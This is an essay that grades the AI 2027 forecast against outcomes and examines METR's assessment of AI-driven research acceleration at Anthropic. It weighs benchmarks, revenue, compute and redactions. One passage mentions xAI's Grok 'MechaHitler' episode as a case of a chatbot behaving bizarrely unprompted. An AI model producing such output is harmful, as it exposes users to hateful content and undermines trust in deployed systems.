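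*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, lists the tests behind the rating. Astra had to find out from code and logs why real OpenAI experiments had failed, and write fast programs for an OpenAI chip. In other tests, it had to cut the time needed to train a small language model, improve a trained model within a fixed budget, and build models for machine-learning competitions.

A computer can score most of this work, so the rating has some of the same weakness as Anthropic's training-code task. Thezvi noted a huge jump in the test of training a small model. He thought the tests were not enough on their own, but were adequate if OpenAI combined them with what its staff had learned from using the model. He also pointed out that Astra scored only slightly higher than Sol on OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, although just one of them passed the threshold.

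Infobae reports that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024. This is strong evidence that the model is useful to them, but giving each researcher an extra engineer would not come close to automating a lab.

People still came up with most of the important ideas. Pre-training researchers, who work on the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every core idea they named for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited it with key insights, and another said his main idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

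These are a few people's recollections, and it is hard to tell who came up with an idea during a conversation. The change is interesting mainly because it involves research taste, the skill that separates a Superhuman Coder from a Superhuman AI Researcher in the scenario. One of the researchers had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

### Activity and results

Many of these records measure effort, which has grown much faster than any apparent results. At OpenAI, the amount of agent work per researcher rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days per calendar day between May and October, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The same Russian news report says frontier models had gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's own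 estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024.

That is about 17% faster, at a company whose agents were doing eleven times as much work as in the spring. The comparison is a little unfair because the two indexes cover different periods and may not match exactly. Research done in October also can't improve a model that OpenAI finished training in August. If the surge in agent work speeds up progress a lot, the effect should appear in 2027's models.

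The number of experiments per active researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, but this evidence is also inconclusive. OpenAI notes that it had much more computing power than in 2025, so some of the extra experiments would have happened without any agents.

Agents seem to have removed some delays. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had failed, but attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Staff also told the company that trying out an experimental tool now takes a day instead of several, TechRadar reports. But work that agents appear to have finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct. At Anthropic, engineers now produce so much code that human review has become a bottleneck.

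*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) reports two case studies from outside the companies in which agents worked on open research questions with no score supplied. The agents did the engineering themselves, but the researchers who had originally studied those questions rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, but the outcome fits the labs' own records, in which agents do best when someone else has defined success.

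Ordinary software development shows a similar gap between activity and finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. The comparison with AI labs is imperfect, because a lab can use a lot of code that it never releases. Even so, the gap is a reason not to assume that eight times the code means anything close to eight times the research.

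## Benchmarks, revenue and compute: the scenario's figures against the outcomes

*AI 2027* includes enough benchmark scores, business figures and compute estimates to compare its pace with that of real events. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo at the AI Futures Project graded their predictions for 2025 and estimated that progress was at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace.

### How the authors arrived at 65%

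Each measure has a pace score, based on the state of the world at the end of 2025. For example, OpenAI was worth $300B when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the story, the leading company reaches $500B two months later, in June. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after six months, so the pace score for valuation is 2/6, or about 0.33.

The authors' own score for valuation was 0.44, according to a comment by Lifland on Steve Newman's blog Second Thoughts. The choice of dates could explain the difference, since early April to late June is closer to 2.6 months than to two, and 2.6/6 is about 0.43. When a forecast covers only a few months, shifting the dates by a couple of weeks changes its score a lot.

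The averaging method also affects the result. The 15 graded predictions have a mean score of 75% and a median of 84%. For their headline figure, Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped the predictions into categories and averaged across the categories, which gave results between 58% and 66%.

The average over single predictions is higher because seven of the 15 are about compute, where reality was mostly on schedule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the seven compute predictions all score 1.0 and that the other eight, two in each of four categories, all score 0.55. The mean of the 15 scores is

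(7 × 1.0 + 8 × 0.55) / 15 = 0.76,

but the mean of the five categories is

(1.0 + 4 × 0.55) / 5 = 0.64.

The authors prefer the categories because they are mostly unsure what abilities a given amount of compute will produce, and they can track abilities directly. That seems right for a forecast about lab automation. But using the categories also means that research uplift, which they can only guess at, counts for as much as all seven compute predictions. If the 65% were a single expert's impression, I would read it as "somewhat behind schedule", and the arithmetic doesn't make it much more precise than that.

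### Benchmark scores

The scenario's clearest miss was on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real Python problems. The scenario predicted that agents would improve from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%, from Claude Opus 4.1, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13.

Participants in the 2025 forecasting survey also overestimated progress on SWE-bench. They expected a score of 88% by the end of the year, and the outcome was 81%. Epoch AI's article on the survey argues that forecasters as a whole shouldn't change their views much because of this. Participants who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. But people can also expect human-level AI to take a long time because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to it, and a slow year on SWE-bench gives them no reason to change their minds.

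OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's problems that models often failed, just over a quarter of the set, and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. The Decoder describes the audit in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Problems with faulty tests make up about 16% of the whole benchmark, so a model that solved every problem correctly could score about 84%, just below the scenario's figure. OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores. Together these flaws make the last ten points hard to interpret, though neither explains why scores stood at 74.5% in mid-2025.

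### Time horizons and the graphing error

The two reported scores for METR's 80% time horizon, 1.04x and 0.66x, differ because they compare the same measured horizons with different predicted curves.

The timelines model behind the scenario produces many possible curves. The AI Futures Project based the score of 1.04x on a central curve from the runs in which the Superhuman Coder (SC) arrives in March 2027, as it does in the story, and adjusted for METR's later revision of its tasks. The score of 0.66x uses the curve on the graph that the team shared in April 2025. That curve contained an error and rose more steeply than the central curve. In the nine months to the end of 2025, AI made as much progress as the central curve predicted for a little over nine months, and as much as the curve on the graph predicted for about six.

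The higher score is a better test of the model than the lower one, which is more useful for testing what readers saw in 2025. The authors think their newer model would have scored between the two.

Even a score of 1.04x says little about 2027, because the scenario's accelerating curve looks much like steady exponential growth at first.

### Revenue, valuation and compute

Revenue grew slightly faster than the scenario predicted. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20B at the end of 2025, compared with a prediction of $18B, and its chief financial officer confirmed that it had passed $20B. Participants in the forecasting survey were much further off on revenue. They underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two, although they overestimated progress on the benchmarks.

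Lifland and Kokotajlo gave revenue and valuation a joint score of 80%. With valuation at 44%, revenue alone must have scored about 116%.

Kokotajlo argues on Second Thoughts that revenue deserves attention because it is closely related to what AI can do in the real world. Readers of the AI Futures Project's blog have objected that a lab can sell more of its AI without getting much closer to AI that works without human coders. One added that competition could keep revenue down even if the models became far more capable. Newman considers the companies' revenue extraordinarily high for such a young technology, but low for systems as capable as the benchmark scores suggest.

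Another weakness of revenue as a measure of lab automation is that customers don't pay for the work a model does inside the company that built it. A model could therefore transform a lab's research before earning anything. But revenue helps pay for the chips the next model needs, which is another reason to track it.

Compute was mostly on schedule, with the possible exception of the largest training run. The authors' best guess is that by the end of 2025 no leading company had carried out a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released that February. They call their uncertainty extremely wide because the companies publish so little about their training runs. If they are right, the industry got the chips that the scenario expected but had not yet used them for a single huge run like Agent-1's.

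### What the 17% score for research uplift means

Research uplift, the authors' newer name for the progress multiplier, had the lowest pace score, at 17%. This score matters most for lab automation.

Newman called uplift the most important part of the forecast and wrote that it was at only 17% of the predicted level. He argued that the overall 65% mainly reflected benchmarks and data centres, which have less to do with what AI achieves in practice.

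Kokotajlo replied that the low score came from overestimating the starting point. When the team wrote *AI 2027*, before METR's first trial came out, they thought AI was already speeding up research more than it was. The trial, in which AI slowed developers down, led them to lower that estimate. They now think the speedup grew about as fast as they had expected during 2025, but from a lower level.

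An example with invented multipliers shows how this produces such a low score:

| | April 2025 | End of 2025 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | 1.15x | 1.33x | 0.18 |
| Revised estimate | 1.02x | 1.18x | 0.16 |

Uplift rose by 0.16, which is 89% of the predicted 0.18. But if the grader measures from the original starting point of 1.15, uplift rose by only 0.03, to 1.18, which is about 17% of the predicted rise. If the grader compares levels at the end of the year instead, AI adds 18% to the pace of research, a little over half the predicted 33%.

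Lifland's explanation doesn't quite match Kokotajlo's. Lifland wrote that the pace was "17% slower than we predicted", which would be a score of 83%. But he also said that the team had compared its latest estimate with the unrevised one for April 2025, which gives 17% in the example, so he probably meant 17% of the predicted pace. Newman added two corrections to his post and said he should have contacted the authors before publishing.

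The forecast depends heavily on whether the lag is treated as a slower pace or a constant delay. The scenario allows 23 months from its publication to the SC. At 17% of the predicted speed, that would take more than eleven years. But the authors say their estimate for the end of 2025 is about the same as their original estimate for the start of the scenario, a delay of eight or nine months. If that delay stayed constant, the SC would arrive around the end of 2027.

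Kokotajlo's interpretation therefore fits the scenario's figures better than Newman's does. Newman still has a point, because the pace of research in the scenario depends on the level of uplift as well as its growth. The AI Futures Project later acknowledged that reality is behind schedule here. All of these figures are guesses. Replying to readers in the AI Futures Project's comment section, one author wrote that the team wished it had better estimates of uplift, and that the score was "arguably" too harsh.

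### The figures for the end of 2026

In the scenario, the leading company reaches $55B in annualized revenue by the end of 2026. Two companies appear to have passed that figure months early. Reuters reported in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (August 2026) that Anthropic had passed it by the end of July. Axios put OpenAI close to $70B in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (September 2026). Neither company has confirmed its figure, and OpenAI's is especially uncertain because a report six weeks earlier had put it at just over $40B.

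Valuations have partly caught up with the scenario, which has a company worth $1T in April 2026. Investors valued OpenAI at $852B in March, and prices on secondary markets, where people trade shares in private companies, put both OpenAI and Anthropic a little above $1T that spring. Lifland considered this about on trend. The scenario's figure for the end of the year is less clear. The February grading gives it as $2.5T, but Lifland later noted that the scenario itself seems to show $3T for December.

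In September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports* that OpenAI was seeking funding at a valuation of about $1.4T. A report of negotiations is weaker evidence than a completed deal. At that valuation, OpenAI's value would have grown 4.7-fold in the 18 months since the scenario came out. The scenario requires growth of 8.3-fold (to $2.5T) or 10-fold (to $3T) in 21 months. Comparing the monthly growth rates gives a pace score of about 0.85 for the $2.5T figure and 0.78 for $3T, well above the 0.44 for 2025. A final grade should use the valuation of whichever company is most valuable at the end of December.

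| Measure | Scenario, end of 2026 | Latest figure | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annualized revenue | $55B | Over $65B (Anthropic, July); near $70B (OpenAI, September) | Press reports, unconfirmed |
| Valuation | $2.5T or $3T | About $1.4T (OpenAI, September) | Press report of talks |
| 80% time horizon | About 120 hours | At least 16 hours at 50% success (Claude Mythos Preview, spring) | METR measurement, at the limit of its tasks |

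The time horizon is the hardest of the three to grade. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and the scenario's figure is 120 hours. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs a good number of tasks the model usually fails, and it has few that are long enough for the newest models.

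A rough calculation suggests that AI fell behind the scenario's curve during 2026. Greenblatt's forecast for the end of the year paired a 50% horizon of 16 hours with an 80% horizon of three hours. METR tested Mythos Preview in March and put its 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, so if the same ratio holds, its 80% horizon was at least three hours. To grow from three hours to 120 by December, the 80% horizon would have to double more than five times in nine months, or about once every seven weeks. The UK AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), which would give about 13 hours by December. But Mythos Preview's true horizon could be much higher than METR's lower bound, and METR would need much longer tasks to measure it.

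### The August regrading

On 16 August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its overall estimate to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's pace, depending on the measures and the type of average. Kokotajlo used 75% for his own forecast. By his calculation, the Automated Coder (AC) would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace, but in early 2028 at 60%.

It is hard to say how much of the rise from 65% reflects faster progress, because the authors also changed what they graded. They dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the bad miss on SWE-bench, and the compute predictions for late 2025. Dropping old predictions can make sense for tracking the current pace, but it means the two headline figures are not directly comparable. The authors also began estimating uplift separately for public and internal models. Uplift still scored far below the other measures, for the same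 reason as before.

The biggest error in August was about public salience, or how much AI matters to the general public. The survey the authors had chosen to measure it showed no increase. They suspected that the survey was a poor measure, because AI seemed much more salient to them than it had a year earlier. A commenter on the forum copy, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), objected that people who work on AI mostly meet others who care about it, and said he trusted the survey more.

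Another objection was that public awareness doesn't make AI improve faster or slower. The authors accepted that they perhaps should have left that category out, which would have raised the pace score and brought their forecast dates forward. The category belongs in a grade for the whole scenario, but it makes little sense in a calculation of when AI will automate coding.

### Whether the authors can grade themselves

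The qualitative predictions take the most judgement to grade, and in February the authors marked most of them as on schedule. Some of these grades are easy to accept. AI agents did appear in 2025 as personal assistants that few people used, and coding agents did catch on quickly, with Claude Code bringing in over $500M a year by September 2025. Other predictions carried little risk of being wrong. The authors admit that their description of how companies train models to follow a written specification was already true when they published it.

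They also recorded misses. In the story, OpenBrain leads its competitors by three to nine months, but the authors estimate that the real lead among the top American companies is no more than two months. They had also predicted that extreme incidents of chatbots behaving bizarrely without prompting would end, and they list the "MechaHitler" episode, involving xAI's Grok, as a possible counterexample.

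A commenter on the February grading pointed out a difference that it had left out. In the story, a company uses a powerful model internally for months, but in reality the public seemed to get the best coding agents within about a month. A co-author agreed and said he had forgotten to mention it. The difference matters for lab automation because a long secret lead would let a company speed up its research well before outsiders noticed.

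Another reader asked how the predictions about Agent-1 could be mostly correct when the original graph seemed to give it an 80% time horizon of a week to a month of work, far beyond any real model. The graphing error may explain part of the mismatch, but the mismatch also shows that a description such as "great at helping with AI research" can seem accurate while the number attached to it is badly wrong.

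By August the authors were harsher about the story's middle chapters. They called the early-2026 chapter on coding automation very accurate, but the mid-2026 chapter more of a miss, because China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort as it does in the story. OpenAI and Anthropic also hadn't matched the security that the fictional OpenBrain has by then.

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review that also grades its own predictions, tells readers to be suspicious when it gives itself a partial hit. Of its ten forecasts from 2025, it counted two hits, five partial hits and three misses. It never edits a prediction after publication, and it gives a reason for every verdict. The *AI 2027* team also published a spreadsheet of their scores, and they chose the 65% as their headline figure when they could have defended 75% or 84%. That is some evidence against deliberate leniency,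 but the problem remains that they chose the measures and decide which ones to drop.

*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside assessment from October 2025, judged the predictions more favorably than the authors did. It concluded that those for August had come true by the end of September, late by "weeks, not months". On SWE-bench, it credited Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 82%, a score obtained by running the model several times on each problem and choosing the best attempt. The authors' figure of 74.5% for the summer doesn't rely on this method. The same model scored 62% on a revised version of OSWorld, the test of basic computer tasks, compared with a prediction of 65%. The revision raised one older model's score and lowered another's, so it is unclear whether it made the test easier.

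Being a month late on a forecast that looked only four or five months ahead means a pace of about 0.8. One commenter calculated that the scenario needed 15 points on SWE-bench in five months, or three a month, and that even counting the repeated attempts, AI had gained 12 in six months, or two a month. That gives a pace score of 0.67, close to the overall figure that the authors published four months later, though the agreement is partly luck because he looked at a single benchmark.

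A different objection in the same discussion was that the predictions for 2025 were not very radical, so even a sceptic might have made similar ones. Another participant wrote that his technical expectations differed from the scenario's only from the start of 2027, when Agent-2 makes human input no longer essential, though still useful. Someone with his views would therefore have expected the scenario to score well for 2025 and 2026.

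Newman similarly argued on Second Thoughts that forecasts of explosive progress and more cautious ones don't differ much until AI is close to matching people at everything. Lifland disagreed. He expects plenty of evidence before then, but worries that it will take careful interpretation and that people may not change their minds without something more obvious.

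## METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic in autumn 2026

When the *AI 2027* team graded their scenario, they could only guess how much AI was speeding up research, because AI companies hold the data needed to estimate this. In August 2026, Anthropic let METR examine some of that data. METR concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

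### What METR saw and what Anthropic removed

METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October with the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). The information Anthropic shared included benchmark scores for unreleased models, the computing power used for different kinds of training, records of algorithmic improvements, staff numbers, code counts and spending on AI agents, according to METR's summary, quoted by Thezvi. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff, covering a wide range of topics but not the most sensitive ones.

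Anthropic turned down a small number of requests for information. METR did not test the unreleased models itself, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received access to them. The estimate therefore relies on scores that Anthropic produced.

ETV Bharat reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access to their models and tokens. METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, had the right to redact anything that was not already public. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

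METR could still tell readers when a finding depended on something Anthropic had removed, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It admits that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than it would like.

Thezvi takes the redactions to mean that METR has a stronger case than it could publish. That may be true, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it, so it may not all support the same conclusion.

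### How METR arrived at 1.9x

The published part of the case rests mainly on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. To compute an index like this, researchers give each model an ability score and each test a difficulty, choosing the values that best explain the models' test results.

METR then placed the scores on a timeline. For a model that Anthropic never released, METR could use the day most employees got access to it. Unreleased models matter most for the recent part of the trend. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* lists three, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training runs ended between July and October 2026.

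The acceleration is the ratio of two slopes:

points gained per year since October 2025 ÷ points gained per year before October 2025 = 1.9

The forum post *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's chart and uses a recent slope of about 29 points a year. Dividing that slope by 1.9 gives about 15 points a year for the earlier period. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

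The 95% confidence interval for the ratio is 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out METR's choice of which models to include, for example. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

Suppose one model solves 80 out of 100 tasks and its successor solves 90. The successor is a small step forward if the ten extra tasks are only slightly harder than the rest, and a big one if they are much harder. The number of solved tasks doesn't measure their difficulty, so whoever computes the index has to assume how hard they are, and the result depends on that assumption. At 1.1x, progress would barely have accelerated, so the index alone is not enough to establish that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed.

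METR's overall judgement of about 2x also draws on non-public evidence. METR wrote that it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3x or 3x. It did not calculate this range as a confidence interval, though Thezvi abbreviates it to one. The team disagreed about the figure, but most of the staff on the project came to believe 2x.

There were reasons to expect a smaller speedup. Ideas get harder to find, and much of AI progress comes from larger training runs, so a company probably has to increase its other inputs enormously to double its overall pace. Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026, according to thezvi.

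### A steeper trend or a single jump

Claude Mythos Preview was a big improvement on Anthropic's earlier models when it appeared in spring 2026, but a single jump can look like a faster trend. Suppose a company normally gains 15 points a year, and one year it gains an extra 10 by building a larger kind of model. Its gain that year is 25 points, 1.7 times the usual amount, but the next year it gains 15 again.

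*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the Mythos Preview jump, gives some reasons to suspect this. Leaked information described the model as part of a new tier, larger than the Opus models, so Anthropic may have used more training compute than its past trend suggests. If so, progress could slow again once compute returns to trend. Anthropic may also optimise its models more heavily for the tests in its own index, which would make them look better there than in Epoch AI's independent index.

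METR argues against a single jump mainly by pointing to the unreleased models. If Mythos Preview had been a one-time gain, its successors should have improved at the old rate, but Models 2 to 4 made a lasting change in the trend look more plausible. Thezvi makes the same argument. He thinks you can still defend a step at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace if you count only the public models, but not if you include the internal ones.

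A jump combined with a steeper slope also fits the data. When dprkay allowed for a jump at Mythos Preview, the slope after it was still 1.63 times the earlier one. The ratio was 1.69 when the new slope started ten weeks after the early version of Mythos Preview, to give staff time to benefit from the model. These are informal fits to a few models, but they suggest that a jump might explain some but not all of the 1.9x.

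METR's chart may also have fewer independent measurements of the recent trend than it has points. According to dprkay, two of the internal models, Model 2 and an early version of Model 3, have the same dates as public models and are probably different versions of the same underlying models.

Outside Anthropic, the trend has been steadier, at about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index and 16 on OpenAI's internal version. METR later published a report on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), and its full title includes a warning that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

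### Compute, hiring and the share due to AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration in Anthropic's progress. Training runs were already getting larger before October 2025, so the earlier trend already reflects steady growth in compute. Compute could make the trend steeper only if its growth rate increased. METR had Anthropic's figures for training compute, and its full report estimated how much of the acceleration came from compute, data and better algorithms.

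This finding covers only the growth of training compute, and a company can also spend more on staff, data and chips for experiments. As dprkay points out, it may not rule out a single jump from one unusually large training run.

The share due to AI is much less certain. METR guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from AI, but it had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's share grew afterwards.

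One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas with AI's help. But another said hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speedup. By dprkay's count, two of the 11 researchers METR quotes mention hiring. One researcher preferred an explanation unrelated to AI, which Anthropic redacted.

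If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the AI-attributable acceleration is

1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.8x.

With the same share, METR's outer values of 1.3x and 3x give 1.24x and 2.6x.

Comparing this with a progress multiplier requires removing the contribution of larger training runs, which Greenblatt puts at one third of AI progress. An overall speedup of 1.8x then requires research to go (1.8 − 1/3) / (2/3) = 2.2 times as fast. The low and high ends of the estimate give about 1.4 and 3.4, so the *AI 2027* figure of 1.9 for the end of the year is well inside the range. These results slightly understate the progress multiplier, because AI was already helping a little in the period METR used for comparison.

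Amodei's guesses offer a rough check on METR's estimate, which implies a speedup of 80%. In February 2026 he put the total speedup from coding models at 15% to 20%, three or four times his figure for six months earlier. If it had kept growing at that rate, it would have reached between 65% and 130% by October. Two guesses by a chief executive are a poor basis for a trend, but they make METR's number less surprising. They also fit METR's view that AI can't explain much of the acceleration in late 2025, when its contribution was still small.

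### What AI could not yet do alone

According to METR, AI at Anthropic mostly sped up research by assisting people and could not yet make very important contributions to the central parts of model training on its own. Staff did describe "signs of life", early cases in which AI did some of this work more independently, and METR expected such contributions to play a larger role soon.

If METR is right, an AI company can therefore double its pace of research long before it has an Automated Coder or a Superhuman AI Researcher. METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's February risk report partly for overlooking the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before full automation.

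METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop progress in the next 12 months, and saw no evidence of significant ones in algorithmic progress, training compute, compute for experiments or data. It said it was not confident in this assessment, and its understanding changed several times as it received more detailed information. Some news reports overstated the result as a finding that no bottlenecks exist. According to thezvi, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers can't check the reasoning.

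Money could be a constraint that METR's list doesn't cover. dprkay reads OpenAI's charts as showing that its heaviest users of AI agents roughly doubled their daily use between 10 July and 15 August, to $7,500 at public prices. Even if the true cost is a tenth of that, he thinks only a few more doublings are affordable. Companies may find ways to use fewer tokens, the small units of text that models process, but he expects this to delay the limit by only a few months. He also suspects that labs already use so much of their training compute for reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, that they may be unable to double that share again.

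### Narrow tasks, catching up and spending

METR lists several reasons why it may have overestimated the acceleration. The AECI covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and AI may be improving more slowly at the vaguer parts of research. Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast by comparison. METR may also have given too little weight to causes other than AI.

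It also lists reasons the estimate could be too low. Some growth rates seem to have risen again recently, more automation could speed up research further, and the AECI has sometimes understated how much a model's real-world effects had grown.

Ramez Naam, who has doubted the benchmark trends throughout, raised several objections in November. One is that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its competitors. A company that starts behind can copy what others have shown to work, so it may improve faster than the leaders without any help from its own AI.

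METR doesn't fully answer this in its report, though its concern about the slow baseline is closely related. The implied slope before October 2025, 15 points a year, is close to Epoch AI's figure for the whole industry. If the AECI and Epoch's index use the same scale, which they may not, this would suggest that Anthropic was not growing unusually slowly. A better test will come in 2027. If Anthropic is in the lead and still gains nearly 30 points a year, Naam's explanation will no longer work, because Anthropic will have no competitors left to catch up with.

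Another of Naam's objections relies on the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano. He reports that they found faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though they leave open how much came from AI. METR answers part of this objection by ruling out faster growth in training compute. It can't rule out hiring, which some of the people it interviewed considered important. Its 80% figure is a guess about this question.

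Naam relies mainly on records of real work inside the companies. From these, he estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on research tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. Estimates from benchmark scores are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. The OpenAI gap would be larger if he had not raised his figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools.

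That is a serious problem for anyone who uses the AECI to predict how long AI can work alone, but a weaker objection to METR's conclusion about speed. An agent that often fails at one-hour tasks can still save a researcher a lot of time if its failures are easy to notice and waste little time, and METR found that most of the benefit came from this kind of assistance. However, METR's data covers only Anthropic, so we can't tell from it whether the companies in Naam's data have sped up as well.

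Naam also called it irresponsible of Anthropic to redact METR's best evidence while telling the public that the company might soon double its pace of progress. OpenAI publishes success rates for its agents month by month, and Naam wants other companies to compete to publish the most useful data.

### Anthropic's own estimates and its threshold

Anthropic had published several lower estimates before METR's report. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic had become less confident in this judgement because its models were reaching the limit of what its most concrete tests could measure.

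METR also read a private version of the risk report, in which the central estimate of the acceleration factor was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said it was plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the private version's figures for one of the leading indicators. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

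| Date | Source | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | Anthropic's public risk report | Significantly faster, but less than 2x |
| August 2026 | Private version of the risk report | Just under 2x |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5x |
| By early November 2026 | Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | About 1.7x |
| November 2026 | METR, from AECI scores | 1.9x |
| November 2026 | METR, overall judgement | About 2x |

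Some rows use different baselines. The August report compares Anthropic's research with the same research without AI, while METR compares recent progress with an earlier period. The last increase, from 1.7x to 1.9x, doesn't mean that progress sped up in those weeks. According to Infobae, METR's figure is higher because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

The difference between "just under" and "just over" two matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets the threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress at the doubling described earlier, which must be plausibly due to AI. Under the version in force since July 2026, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects such a pace. Shortly before METR published its report, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares, that it "may imminently meet"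 this threshold.

Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, says that the models of 15 July had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

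METR's findings easily support AI as a plausible cause. Whether progress has doubled in the policy's sense is less clear. METR's central estimate is right at the threshold, but it covers well-specified tasks, whereas the policy is about overall progress. METR's baseline is also the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy uses the fastest pace Anthropic sustained before AI contributed much. If an earlier period was faster, the policy's ratio is below two. However, Anthropic only has to *expect* a doubling, and it would be hard to rule one out given METR's data.

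Sam McCandlish, who is responsible for applying the policy at Anthropic, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR is worried about. He said Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including its status under the policy.

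His argument is reasonable for technical details such as a new training method, but it probably doesn't apply to everything METR found useful. For instance, a figure for how much of the speedup came from hiring would tell competitors little they don't already know and would help outsiders judge the 80% estimate.

### What doubled progress implies about researchers

Cotra argues that a doubling of the overall pace of progress is a much bigger change than it sounds, because AI must be speeding up the researchers by far more than a factor of two.

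Progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute. Let s be the yearly gain from algorithms and c the yearly gain from compute. If total progress doubles while c stays the same, the gain from algorithms has to rise to 2(s + c) − c = 2s + c, which is 2 + c/s times what it was before. This multiple is 2.5 if algorithms used to contribute twice as much as compute, and 3 if they contributed equally. Cotra widens this to a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain.

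Cotra also gives labour a weight of one half, as in the first illustration of the progress multiplier, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. For algorithms to improve 2 to 3 times as fast, researchers must therefore work 4 to 9 times as fast.

Finally, faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic can't hire people much faster than before, so AI has to help more and more to keep progress at its new pace. Cotra's rough guess is that after several months of this, the speedup in labour would be about 10x, meaning that researchers would do everything ten times as fast, including thinking and talking.

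She notes that this is close to the 12x from the Slack polls, though poll answers may reflect tasks people chose because AI does them well.

Conversely, someone who has watched these researchers at work and finds 10x unbelievable should conclude that one of the assumptions is wrong. The AECI may overstate progress, hiring and other causes may have contributed more than METR thinks, or algorithmic progress may depend more on compute and data than on researchers' time. Outsiders can't tell which, because the most useful evidence is redacted from METR's report.

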